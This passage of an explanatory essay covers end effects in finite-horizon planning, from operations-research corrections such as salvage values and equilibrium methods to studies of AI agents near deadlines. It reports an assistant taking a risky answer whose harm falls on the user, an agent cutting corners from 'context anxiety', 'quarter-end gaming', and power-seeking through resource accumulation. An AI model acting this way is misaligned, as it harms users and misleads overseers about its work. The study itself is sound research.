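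The theorem requires T to be long enough and the system to be controllable, meaning that the planner can steer it from any state to any other. For nonlinear systems, the corresponding result in the survey is only local. Another line of proof assumes strict dissipativity, which roughly means that time spent away from the steady state causes a loss the planner can't fully recover later. In the fishery, the stock grows less in any year when its growth starts from a level other than 50 tonnes, and the planner can gain at most 50 tonnes by running down the stock. An optimal plan therefore spends only a limited number of years far from 50 tonnes, however long it is. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) gives the general argument, and *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) traces early versions that combine dissipativity with a controllability condition.

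The turnpike result can fail if the agent is too impatient. *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (2021) gives the example of a quantity that doubles at every step unless a controller pushes it back, and that must stay between −1 and 1. The proof that 0 is the turnpike works for discount factors of at least 3/5. If the discount factor is too low, the best path goes to the upper limit of 1 instead of staying near 0. The stock in the earlier table has no turnpike at any positive level because it doesn't grow, so the owner can't use any of it and still hold it steady.

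### What a rolling horizon fixes

A rolling planner never reaches the final liquidation, but it can repeat the same mistake at every step, like the workshop manager with a two-day window. This happens because each step it takes is the first step of a new plan, and the cutoff is always the same distance away.

With γ = 0.95, an owner who follows a fixed ten-period plan uses up the whole stock by the end of the tenth period. An owner who makes a new ten-period plan every period never empties the stock, but uses 12.5% of what remains each period, while the best endless plan uses 5%. After 20 periods, this owner has 7% of the original stock left, compared with 36% under the best endless plan.

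In the fishery with a maximum catch of 35 tonnes, a long enough window removes the bias completely. The table shows where the fishery settles if the planner always looks the same number of years ahead.

| Years in the rolling window | Tonnes left after each year's fishing | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 32 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 43 | 24.5 |
| 5 or more | 50 | 25 |

With a two-year window, the fishery survives indefinitely but gives up more than a third of its possible catch. Nothing in its records would look like an end effect, since the catch is steady. Only a comparison with a fishery run on a longer window would reveal the loss.

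In lot-sizing, Federgruen and Tzur's findings suggest that a window covering a few orders is often enough to get the first decision exactly right. Where no exact forecast horizon is available, a planner can choose a window based on the loss it will accept. The truncation bound γᴺr/(1 − γ) also holds for a rolling horizon if rewards are never negative, because each new plan is worth at least as much as the remainder of the old one. In *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming*, Siddig, Song and Khademi (2021) derive a similar bound for discounted problems with uncertain data, which a planner can use to calculate a sufficient window. For problems with a real end, they propose varying the window's length with the state of the system.

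Lengthening the window slightly can raise costs. If the factory faces a constant demand of 10 units a week, a rolling three-week window leads it to make three weeks' supply at a time, which is the best policy and costs about 26.7 a week. With a four-week window, the cheapest plan is a single run of 40 units, which the factory repeats every four weeks at a cost of 27.5 a week. A fixed rule of making three weeks' supply would therefore do better than optimising over each four-week window. Wagner describes research that found, more generally, that an approximate rule can outperform the exact solution of each finite problem in a rolling schedule.

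## How do operations researchers correct end effects?

The most direct correction is to extend the plan past the years of interest and discard the extra years. The end of the horizon still distorts the plan, but only in years that nobody will act on. The planner has to know how many years to add and what will happen in them.

The number of extra years depends on the decision. The machine, for example, costs 100, saves 15 a year and lasts 20 years. A truncating planner buys it only if at least seven years remain, so the plan needs six extra years to get this purchase right in the last year of interest. It needs ten extra years to choose the machine over the overhaul that saves 20 a year for eight years. Choosing correctly between the wind farm and the gas plant takes 18 extra years, so a modeller who wants to get that choice right up to 2050 has to run the model to 2068.

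Extra years also take computing power that the modeller could use for detail. In the energy studies that Ruiz Manuel and colleagues reviewed, models with foresight over the whole period had a median of one region and 16 time steps per year, compared with nine regions and 2,920 time steps for models with little or no foresight.

A higher discount rate reduces the number of extra years needed, because it gives less weight to later costs and benefits. A cost of €1,000 in 2050 is equivalent to €671 in 2010 at a rate of 1% a year, but only €22 at 10%. Needing fewer extra years is a poor reason to raise the rate, since doing so also changes which plan is best. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues note that higher rates often delay low-carbon technologies.

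Forest Resource Management offers two rules for deciding when a planning horizon is long enough. The horizon should cover at least one rotation (the time from planting to felling), and preferably two. It should also be long enough that adding another period makes little difference to the plan for the first period.

The second rule can take a while to satisfy. Walker studied the scheduling of Arabic courses at the Defense Language Institute, a US military school. With a three-year horizon, the cheapest plan employed 188 instructors in the first year. With horizons of four, five and six years, it employed 164, 156 and 168. Most of the courses last 63 weeks, and the three-year plan starts them early in the first year, in the middle of the second and late in the third. Much of the teaching for the courses that start in the third year therefore falls in the fourth, which the plan doesn't count.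 A school that followed this plan would need 230 instructors in the fourth year, compared with 194 under a plan that allowed for later years.

### Valuing what is left

A planner who can't extend the horizon can place a terminal value on whatever will remain there. For equipment, a common choice is straight-line salvage, which assumes that a machine loses an equal part of its price each year. If the firm buys the machine with n years left, its salvage value at the horizon is 100(20 − n)/20, or 100 − 5n. The net gain in the plan is then

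15n − 100 + (100 − 5n) = 10n

This is positive for every n, so the planner correctly buys the machine even in the last year. The table compares this rule with a flat salvage value of 100, which ignores the machine's age. It also includes a bad machine that costs the same but saves only 3 a year.

| Years left | Good machine, no salvage | Good machine, straight-line | Bad machine, straight-line | Bad machine, flat 100 |
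|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 200 | −40 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | −20 | 30 |
| 6 | −10 | 60 | −12 | 18 |
| 1 | −85 | 10 | −2 | 3 |

The bad machine saves 60 over its life, so it is never worth buying for 100. With a flat salvage value, the planner expects to get the full price back and treats any saving as profit. Overvaluing a resource gives the planner a reason to accumulate it, which is wasteful in a factory and could be dangerous in an AI agent that might seek power.

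Straight-line salvage in effect charges the firm rent of 5 a year for a machine that saves 15. Some energy models charge a yearly rent explicitly. According to Ruiz Manuel and colleagues, the packages TEMOA and PyPSA convert construction costs into yearly payments and count only those due before the horizon, while TIMES and OSeMOSYS subtract a salvage value. The two approaches agree if the salvage value equals the discounted value of the remaining payments. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the machine's yearly payment is 8.02 and its salvage value after ten years is 62, compared with 50 under straight-line salvage.

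Both approaches can fail because they start from what the machine cost, while its real value at the horizon depends on what it will save the firm afterwards. Suppose the price of a new machine will fall to 50 at the horizon. A year's use of a new machine will then cost only 2.5, so each remaining year of the old machine's life is worth 2.5 instead of 5. The true gain from buying now is

15n − 100 + 2.5(20 − n) = 12.5n − 50

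With fewer than four years left, the firm should wait for the cheaper machine. A planner using straight-line salvage would buy at once.

In a linear program, a requirement's shadow price is the amount total cost would rise if the requirement rose by one unit. The right terminal value for a resource is the discounted sum of the shadow prices of all the later requirements it will help meet. Planners seldom know these prices in advance, and Walker warns that a poor guess can cause worse end effects than plain truncation.

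Inventory left at the end of a plan also needs a terminal value. Fisher and colleagues add one to the objective of a short production plan. They develop it from the economic order quantity model, the standard way to calculate the best size for an order or production run when demand is steady.

For example, the factory that sells 10 units a week does best in the long run by making 30 units at a time, which costs 26.7 a week. Ten units left at the horizon would cover a week of sales at no further cost, so they are worth 26.7. Another 10 would cover a second week but cost 10 to store until then, so they are worth 16.7. The table applies these values to a two-week plan with a single run.

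| Units made now | Setup and storage | Value of leftover stock | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 30 | 80 | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| 40 | 100 | 43.3 | 56.7 |

The planner now makes 30 units instead of the 20 it would make under plain truncation. With the same values, a four-week plan also starts with a run of 30 units instead of 40.

Fisher and colleagues report that their procedure matches the best long-run policy when demand in each period equals its long-run average. They also tested it in a rolling schedule under several demand patterns, against Wagner and Whitin's exact method and the Silver–Meal heuristic, a common rule of thumb. With few exceptions, it did significantly better for modest to long horizons. Its weakness is that it depends on a forecast of average demand. For example, if the factory were about to discontinue the product, the leftover units would be worth nothing.

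### Requiring a good final state

A terminal constraint specifies what must remain at the horizon, so the planner doesn't have to put a value on it. The planner then looks for the best plan that meets the constraint. As Ikonen notes, a common constraint for energy storage is that the store must finish at its starting level, the same rule already seen with reservoirs. The rule's weakness is that the starting level may be a poor one to return to.

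A terminal constraint also applies whether or not the final state is worth its cost. If the firm must own a working machine at the horizon, it will replace one that breaks down with six years left. That is right for the machine that saves 15 a year, but the firm would also have to buy the one that saves only 3.

*Forest Resource Management* requires the trees to average at least 17 years old at the end of its 20-year plan. To choose this number, the text starts from a forest in a steady state, where the owner fells an equal area every year. If the trees are R years old at felling, their average age is (R + 1)/2. The most profitable felling age is 40 on the poorer land and 30 on the better land, which gives average ages of 20.5 and 15.5 years. Weighting these by area gives 17.93 years. The text sets the requirement a little lower because the forest may not reach the full figure in 20 years.

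The requirement could not have been much higher. In one version of the plan, the owner must produce 280,000 cords in the first decade and 295,000 in the second at the lowest cost. With those targets, the highest average age that any plan can achieve is about 17.04 years, so no plan could have met a requirement of 17.93. Near the limit, raising the required average by just ten days would add about $19,000, or 1%, to a discounted cost of $1.9 million.

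A forest can also have an acceptable average age but a poor balance of age groups. Without harvest targets, the planner could meet the 17-year rule by keeping 11,100 acres of the oldest trees and cutting down the other 25,900 acres in the second decade, which would leave saplings on 70% of the forest. According to the text, an alternative is to prescribe the final area of every age group, but the right areas are hard to know in advance, and prescribing them would leave the planner too little freedom.

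### Assuming a steady pattern after the horizon

With an equilibrium method, the planner models the first years in full and assumes that everything afterwards follows a simple pattern. The plan itself determines the level of that pattern. In the primal equilibrium method, which Alan Manne proposed in 1970, the planner repeats the same activities every year after the horizon or increases them at a fixed rate. The dual equilibrium method, which Richard Grinold developed, instead assumes that the prices of later requirements stay constant apart from discounting.

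A small example from Walker can be pictured as a depot that buys batteries. The depot needs 1 unit of capacity in the first year and 2 in every later year. A battery costs 1 and supplies 1 unit in its first year, 0.8 in its second and nothing after that. The depot can buy fractions of a battery, and the discount factor is 0.9. The requirements never end, so the full problem has infinitely many conditions.

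Under the primal method, the depot buys the same amount, x, every year from the third onwards. From the fourth year, every condition is x + 0.8x ≥ 2, so x must be at least 1.11. Under the cheapest plan, the depot buys 1 battery in the first year, 1.2 in the second and 1.11 a year afterwards, at a discounted cost of 11.08.

Under the dual method, the planner multiplies every condition from the third year onwards by its discount weight and adds them together. If b is the number of batteries bought in the second year and X is the discounted total of later purchases, the result is a single condition:

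0.8b + 1.72X ≥ 20

The 20 is the discounted sum of all the later requirements (2 + 0.9 × 2 + …). The 1.72 is what one battery supplies over its two years, 1 + 0.9 × 0.8. The cheapest plan is again to buy 1 battery and then 1.2, at a discounted cost of 11.05.

The primal method excludes some plans that the depot could carry out, so the cost it finds is never below the true minimum. The dual method lets a surplus in one year offset a shortage in another. This also allows some plans that the depot couldn't carry out, so the cost it finds is never above the true minimum. The best endless plan must therefore cost between 11.05 and 11.08, and in this example it costs exactly what the dual method gives.

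Grinold's 1983 paper, *Model Building Techniques for the Correction of End Effects*, compares four methods and concludes that the dual equilibrium method is best. One advantage over salvage values is that the planner has to assume only how prices will change after the horizon, and the model calculates their level. Grinold thought the main drawback was that the method is not simple, and people would have to understand it before they used it widely.

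Murphy and Soyster replied three years later that the extra complexity is sometimes unnecessary. They agreed that the dual method has better analytical properties, but showed that in some situations the primal method gives equivalent results. They also found that charging for capital by the year, like the rent of 5 on the machine, leads to a similar but somewhat less efficient model.

Commercial planning software includes an ending much like the primal one. According to Energy Exemplar's documentation page *LT Plan End Effects Method*, the default setting assumes that the last year repeats forever. The user must enter a nonzero discount rate, because the repeated costs would otherwise add up to infinity.

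The primal method works badly if the assumed pattern is wrong. A factory that had to make the same amount every week would pay for a setup each time, at a cost of 50 a week instead of 26.7. Allowing the pattern to repeat every three weeks would solve this, and Walker describes such cyclical versions. The assumed pattern may also be impossible to reach in time. When Walker applied the primal method to an eight-year version of the Army's personnel program, the resulting problem had no feasible plan.

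### Measuring the remaining error

Since the true minimum lies between the two costs, solving both versions shows how much error could remain. Walker turns this into a procedure, which a 1985 dissertation by A. Svoronos had also proposed. The planner chooses a horizon and a tolerance, solves the primal and dual versions, and stops if their costs are close enough. Otherwise, the planner lengthens the horizon and tries again. The planner carries out the primal plan because the dual plan may be impossible.

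For the Army's enlistment and promotion program, the lowest possible cost with a 20-year horizon was between 524.3 and 528.1 in the model's units, a gap of less than 1%. Walker then forced both versions of the model to use the enlistments from the truncated plan. This raised the lower limit to 538.5, so those enlistments cost at least 1.9% more than necessary.

In the truncated plan, the share of recruits on six-year contracts falls from 22% to 6% in year 16, the first year such a contract would run past the horizon. Under the primal method, the share stays at 18% from then until the end. Walker cautions that part of the change may reflect an arbitrary choice among equally good truncated plans.

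At the language school, the two versions were within about 1% of each other with a three-year horizon. As the horizon grew from three years to six, they called for between 158 and 164 instructors in the first year, while the truncated plans called for between 156 and 188. Walker reports that finding a plan guaranteed to be within 1% of the best took as little as twice the computation of finding a truncated plan.

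A tight bound on cost does not guarantee that the first decision is close to the best one. Using the first-year schedule with 188 instructors raises the school's total discounted cost by only 0.3% to 1.4%, because the total includes infinitely many later years. A plan could therefore be within 1% of the lowest cost and still employ far too many people in its first year. Managers who care about that year should compare the two plans' staffing as well as their total costs.

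The limits also depend on what the planner assumes about later requirements. Walker tested this by letting the number of Arabic courses rise from 78 to 102 a year. The first-year schedules that assumed no growth were still close to the best.

### Terminal values that make any horizon exact

Straight-line salvage led to the right decision about the good machine no matter how few years were left, and the inventory values did the same for the factory with both two-week and four-week plans. In both cases, the terminal values of the final states were correct for the continuing problem, at least relative to one another.

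The general result follows from Bellman's equation. Write V\*(s) for the value of state s when the agent acts as well as possible forever. Then

V\*(s) = the largest r(s, a) + γE[V\*(s′)] over all actions a

If the backward recursion starts with V₀ = V\* instead of V₀ = 0, the first step gives V₁ = V\*, because each step computes the right-hand side of the equation for V\*. The second step gives V₂ = V\* for the same reason, and so on. The best first action is therefore the same for every horizon, even one step.

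In the workshop with γ = 0.95, owning the new machine is worth 7/(1 − 0.95) = 140. Owning the old one is worth 0.95 × 140 = 133, because the best choice is to upgrade immediately. In a one-day plan with these terminal values, running the old machine is worth 4 + 0.95 × 133 = 130.35 and upgrading is worth 133, so the manager upgrades. If the terminal values were zero, the manager would run the old machine instead.

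Finding V\* means solving the endless problem that the planner was trying to avoid, but an estimate may be good enough. The workshop manager upgrades as long as the new machine's estimated value is at least 4.22 above the old one's, and the true difference is 7. More generally, with a horizon of N steps, estimates that are wrong by at most ε change the apparent value of any action today by at most γᴺε. The planner can therefore limit this error with either a longer horizon or a better estimate.

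Engineers use this trade-off in model predictive control, a form of rolling-horizon planning for vehicles, robots and industrial equipment. The controller minimises the sum of its costs over a short horizon and a terminal cost for everything later. Some researchers now train a neural network to estimate that terminal cost. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a truck on a simulated three-lane motorway. The network learned by trial and error to predict the future cost of collisions, unsafe gaps, departures from the desired speed and other undesirable driving.

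Each version of the controller drove 100 simulated trips with imperfect sensor readings, planning in steps of 0.2 seconds.

| Steps ahead | Trips with a collision, no terminal cost | Average cost, no terminal cost | Trips with a collision, learned terminal cost | Average cost, learned terminal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 234,519 | 0% | 1,475 |
| 2 | 0% | 1,769 | 0% | 585 |
| 3 | 0% | 830 | 0% | 329 |
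| 4 | 0% | 1,259 | 0% | 979 |
| 5 | 0% | 754 | 1% | 1,872 |

With one planning step and no terminal cost, the controller keeps its speed until it is too close to a slower vehicle. The learned terminal cost prevents this by penalizing small gaps in advance. But adding a second planning step also eliminated the collisions, so the largest improvement applies only to the one-step horizon.

Hamze and colleagues emphasise that a three-step controller with the learned terminal cost had a lower cost than a five-step controller without it, 329 against 754. This result is less secure because costs varied greatly between trips, with standard deviations of 1,488 and 2,019, so chance could account for part of the difference. When the researchers removed the sensor noise, the five-step controller did better, with a cost of 448 and no collisions, against 1,015 and one collision for the three-step controller.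 Despite its shorter horizon, the three-step controller also took longer to make each decision, about 92 milliseconds against 18.

The researchers also tried estimating the terminal cost by simulating a simple driving rule beyond the horizon. With a planning horizon of one step, simulating ten steps beyond it reduced the share of trips with collisions from 86% to 39%. Doubling the simulation to 20 steps produced more collisions at every planning horizon tested. The simulation assumed that other vehicles never change lanes, and its errors accumulated as it ran further ahead.

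A learned terminal cost must also measure the same objective as the rest of the plan. In some training runs, Hamze and colleagues penalised departures from the desired speed three, five or ten times as heavily as the controller did. The network still trained stably, but the controller drove worse because it was adding costs on different scales.

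## Do AI agents behave differently as the end approaches?

An agent can respond to an approaching end only if it can tell that the end is near. In reinforcement learning, this depends on how researchers set up the training, especially on why an episode stops. A football team that is a goal behind should play differently in the 89th minute because the 90-minute limit is part of the game. Researchers who want a simulated robot to learn to keep walking may also stop every episode after 1,000 steps, but they do it so that the robot can practise from many starting positions.

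### Time limits in training

Suppose a machine earns 7 a day and breaks down for good unless the agent services it every evening, at a cost of 2. If the task lasts three days, the best plan is to service the machine on the first two evenings and skip the third, which earns 21 − 4 = 17. An agent that sees only whether the machine is working can't follow this plan, because every working day looks the same to it. Its best option is to service the machine every evening, which earns 15. With daily servicing, a working machine will earn another 15, 10 or 5, depending on the day. An agent that learns a single value for all three days will settle on something like 10, which is too low on the first day and too high on the last.

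Now suppose the owner will run the machine indefinitely, and the trainer stops each episode after 20 days only for convenience. With a discount factor of 0.95, a machine that earns 5 a day after servicing is worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100. But if the training program treats the stop as a real end, it records a future value of zero after one day in every 20. An agent that can't see the clock then learns a value V that satisfies

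V = 5 + 0.95 × (19/20) × V

This gives a V of about 51. The mistake has the same effect as lowering the discount factor to about 0.90, so the agent is too impatient every day. For example, an upgrade that costs 15 and brings in an extra 1 a day from tomorrow is worth 19, but this agent would value it at about 9 and turn it down. An agent that can see the clock learns to skip the service on day 20, which is a more familiar end effect.

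Fabio Pardo and colleagues describe both problems in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). When the limit is part of the task, they give the agent the remaining time as an extra input. When the limit is only a convenience, they add the agent's own estimate of the final state's value, as a learned terminal value. Gymnasium, a widely used software interface for training environments, now reports "terminated" and "truncated" as separate signals, so trainers can treat the two cases differently. Depending on these choices, the same agent in the same environment can learn an end effect, general impatience or neither.

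### Little time and little to lose

A nearby end can also change how much risk an agent takes. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose budgets rise and fall with their rewards. An agent has to stop when its budget reaches zero, but it doesn't bear losses beyond its budget. This makes gambling attractive to an agent with little budget left. But an agent that runs out loses all its later rewards, and this loss is greater when more time remains.

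The smallest example is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays 1. The gold coin pays 10 or costs 10 with equal probability, so it averages zero. A player starts with 1 and wants the largest expected sum at the end.

If there is only one round, silver leaves the player with 2. Gold leaves 11 or nothing, an average of 5.5, so the player should choose gold. A player who enters the last round with an amount b, up to 10, expects to finish with b + 1 from silver and (b + 10)/2 from gold, so gold is better when b is below 8.

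With three rounds to play, taking silver first leaves 2 with two rounds to go, a position worth 6.5. Taking gold first leaves 11 half the time and ends the game otherwise. A player with 11 and two rounds to go should gamble again, because a loss would still leave 1 to gamble with in the last round. That position is worth ½ × 22 + ½ × 5.5 = 13.75, so taking gold first is worth half of that, or 6.88. The same recursion gives the values for longer games.

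| Rounds in the game | Expected final sum, silver first | Expected final sum, gold first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 6.50 | 6.88 |
| 5 | 7.63 | 7.72 |
| 8 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

In games of nine or more rounds, silver is the better first choice. A player who starts a ten-round game with silver has no reason to switch to gold later, because by the last round they have 10, which is too much to risk. So the end of the game makes gambling worthwhile only for a player who reaches it with almost nothing.

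Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. An agent with a large enough budget takes the action with the highest expected reward, and the budget needed to do so shrinks as the end approaches. An agent with a small budget puts survival first when the horizon is long and considers only possible gains when it is short.

They also describe an AI assistant whose budget is the patience of the person it is helping. The assistant can ask for more detail (+1 for certain), give a moderate answer (+10 with a 90% chance, otherwise −20) or give an extreme answer (+10 with a 95% chance, otherwise −100). The moderate answer has the highest expected reward, at 7 against 4.5 for the extreme one. Now suppose the person has 10 units of patience left and the assistant has one reply to give. The assistant can lose at most 10, so its expected reward is 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for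 the extreme one. It therefore picks the extreme answer, and if that goes badly, the person bears the harm beyond those 10 units.

Increasing the penalty for a very bad answer doesn't help, because the assistant loses at most 10 whether the penalty is 100 or 10,000. The researchers suggest rewarding a safe alternative instead, or lengthening the horizon. In their example, an assistant with a small budget stops choosing the risky answer once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 exchanges.

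The same researchers gave the coin game to five language models and asked for the first move. All five took silver when the game had ten rounds. With three rounds, the reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) took gold if the prompt let them think for as long as they needed, and silver if it told them to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, took silver.

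The ten-round and three-round prompts differ only in the number of rounds, so the design isolates the length of the horizon. But the researchers offer the comparison as an illustration, without statistical tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's switch may have come from inconsistent working. It reasoned backwards correctly in the three-round game, capping losses at the budget, but in the ten-round game it counted the full loss of 10 in the last round. If it had used that method in the three-round game, it would have chosen silver there too.

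### The last round of a repeated game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

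Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects today may face retaliation tomorrow. But this reason disappears if both players know there are exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so both defect in it. Play in round nine then can't affect what happens in round ten, so both defect in round nine, and the same argument works back to round one. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. Two players who reason this way, and who expect each other to, earn 10 points each instead of 30.

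The argument holds only if the opponent reasons the same way. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player facing it for ten rounds earns 14 points by always defecting, 30 by always cooperating, and 32 by defecting only in the last round. A model that defected only in round ten would therefore give clear evidence of an end effect.

Cooperation can be the better strategy when the end is uncertain. Suppose the match ends after each round with probability p, and the opponent cooperates until the player defects, then always defects. Always cooperating earns 3/p on average. Always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, or 5 + (1 − p)/p on average. Always cooperating earns at least as much when p is 50% or less.

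In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which language models played one another and standard strategies such as tit for tat. For every move, the prompt gave the payoffs, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after the round. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well had more copies in the next phase. Three tournaments used the same two models, each with a different chance of ending.

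| Chance of ending after each round | Average length in rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 4 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2% | 96% |

In the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini's play changed in the direction that theory predicts, and by phase five it held 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had been eliminated by phase three. Hostile opponents can't explain much of Gemini's change, because about three in four moves were the first of a match, before the model had seen its opponent do anything. However, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

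Payne and Alloui-Cros also looked at the models' short explanations for their moves. Two language models coded a 10% sample of almost 32,000 explanations for any mention of how long the match might last. In the 25% tournaments, Gemini models cooperated on 62.5% of moves when they mentioned the horizon and on 82% when they didn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that reasoning about time helps determine the models' choices. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but a model that defects for some other reason may also mention the likely end to justify its move. Models that mentioned the end didn't always defect. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the match would end and then cooperated because this "could foster trust".

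When a game has the same chance of ending after every round, the expected number of remaining rounds stays constant, as it does with a fixed discount factor. The tournaments therefore test whether models respond to a short expected future, and Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly did. To test whether models respond to an approaching end, researchers would have to announce a fixed number of rounds and compare the last few with the earlier ones.

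### Running a business until a known date

Some newer benchmarks give agents a fixed end. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The agents set prices, buy advertising, pay for product development and negotiate with large customers. The score is the cash in hand at the end, so the goal is also limited to those 500 days.

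An agent that understood this would gradually stop paying for anything that brings in money only after day 500. There is a hint of this in Claude Fable 5's best run, which finished with $12.6 million. On day 469, the model wrote code to forecast its cash over the remaining weeks. It assumed that weekly spending on operations, such as customer support, would fall from $35,000 in week 68 to $7,000 in week 72. In its central scenario, the company loses only about a fifth of its customers over the same period. This looks like an end effect, but week 72 is only partly inside the 500 days, and we don't know how the model would have budgeted if the company had another 500 days ahead.

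Other runs are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its best run with $11.3 million and had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers around the middle of its best run. A company without customers has no subscription income, so an agent maximizing its cash on day 500 would normally keep profitable customers until close to the end. In these two runs, the agents may have given up on growth or lost customers they wanted to keep, rather than timed a liquidation.

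Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. No model they tested finished with more than it started with. The models may have invested as though they had more time. In its best 500-day run, Claude Fable 5 had spent its cash down to about $626,000 by day 30, and this paid off only much later. It may also be that even a good manager would struggle to make a profit from a new company in 50 days. Final cash alone can't separate these explanations. Testing whether the agents responded to the shorter horizon would require comparing what they spent on development and advertising in the first 50 days of both versions.

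The benchmark mostly measures general planning ability. Only three of the 16 models ever finished a 500-day run with more than their starting cash, and none matched a simple rule-based program that made almost all its choices in advance and ended with $15.8 million.

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, reach a similar view of planning ability using a different kind of business. Their agents buy fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over a simulated 90-day quarter. In some versions, restaurants that receive less than they ordered gradually place smaller orders, so a shortage in one week reduces the wholesaler's sales several weeks later. The study covers 859 runs by 16 models.

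Only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. GPT-6 Astra did best with $7,749, compared with $10,795 for a scripted expert. The models often identified problems in writing without acting on them. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. Shortages drove customers away in 323 quarters. Models linked the shortages to the lost customers in writing in 69 of those quarters, and protected all their customers within three days in only 12.

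The models neglected delayed costs even though the score included them, so this neglect isn't an end effect. Bansal and colleagues scored the change in the value of the business, including its remaining stock. They deducted stock that the business can't sell before it spoils and the cost of customers lost through earlier shortages. These deductions act as terminal values and remove much of the reason for an end effect. Bansal and colleagues say they included them to block "quarter-end gaming".

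The results also show how easily an observer could mistake poor planning for an end effect. All nine models whose purchases the researchers analysed in detail bought between 5% and 42% less produce than the fixed rule. Someone who looked only at the last week of the quarter would see low stocks and might conclude that the agent was running the business down, when it had been understocking since the beginning.

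To train a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers restarted old runs from a morning between day 60 and day 85 and rewarded attempts that earned more than the original. In groups with both successes and failures, the model ordered about 100 kg less in the last five days of the quarter in successful attempts than in failed ones. Rewarding such attempts could teach a model to cut its orders as the quarter ends. However, the successful attempts also differed in other ways, such as having less spoilage, so the smaller orders may have contributed little to their success.

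### When the agent decides to stop

Language model agents often have no fixed end and stop when they consider the work done. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on puzzles in which they had to discover hidden rules by experiment. It compared giving every agent a set number of experiments with letting agents submit an answer at any time.

When models could choose when to stop, some stopped very early. In a puzzle about alien genetics, DeepSeek-V3 went from about 71 tool calls to 12, although its score rose slightly. Qwen3-235B lost 6.4 points on a puzzle about letter sequences, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points on the other two puzzles. These differences concern how well a model judges when it has learned enough. No deadline was approaching when the models chose for themselves, so stopping early can't be a reaction to one.

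In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) studied when agents stop in much longer sessions. They asked coding agents to write programs that play games, from a simple dungeon game to StarCraft II and Civilization. The instructions gave no budget or deadline. Agents that had seen clear evidence of success usually polished their work some more and then stopped. In most dungeon game sessions, the agent never saw such evidence, and the amount of text before the session ended depended mainly on the model.

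Huang and Xiao measure this amount in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, excluding text that a model rereads. The typical figure ranged from about 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. For six of the seven models tested on several games, the median hardly changed between games, although individual sessions varied two- or threefold.

Most sessions stopped before the model filled its context window, the limited amount of text it can hold at once. When the window fills up, the software replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary. Of 330 stops that Huang and Xiao examined, only 38 came from sessions with a summary, and 24 of those were by a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents also didn't seem to keep track of the time. Some information about the clock leaked into 95 of 101 sessions that the researchers checked, but only one agent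 reasoned about it, and not in connection with stopping. A model might still stop early because it expects to run out of room later. The researchers can't rule this out from the records, because most of the newest models' private reasoning is hidden.

A believed limit did seem to affect behavior in a case reported in 2025 by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. According to the company, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". Its engineers enabled a window of a million tokens but capped use at 200,000, and the model then reportedly worked normally. This comes closer than the other studies to isolating a response to an approaching end, because the engineers changed the model's estimate of its remaining room while still limiting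 the room it could use. However, this is an engineering report without published counts or a controlled comparison. It also concerns hurried work, and an agent that rushes to finish may behave quite differently from one that sells off assets because they will soon be worthless to it.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies both gives capable agents a time-bounded goal and measures whether they liquidate assets or neglect upkeep as the deadline approaches. *CEO-Bench* comes closest to setting such a goal, but it has no comparison group whose company continues after day 500.

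The wholesale simulator could provide one, because it can restart a run from any morning with the same stock, customers and future random events. Researchers could restart a business from day 60 and tell one group of agents that only cash on day 90 counts. They could tell a second group that the business will continue after day 90 and that its condition on that day matters, and a third group that only cash on day 180 counts.

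If the first group cut its purchases and stopped protecting customers as day 90 approached, while the other two did not, the deadline would be the likely cause. The comparison would work even for agents that always understock, because a general weakness in planning should affect all three groups. The researchers could then move the first group's deadline to day 75. If the cuts came earlier, that would suggest the agents had reasoned about the deadline rather than picked up a habit of winding down after about 90 days.

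## Does a deadline in the goal remove the reasons to seek power?

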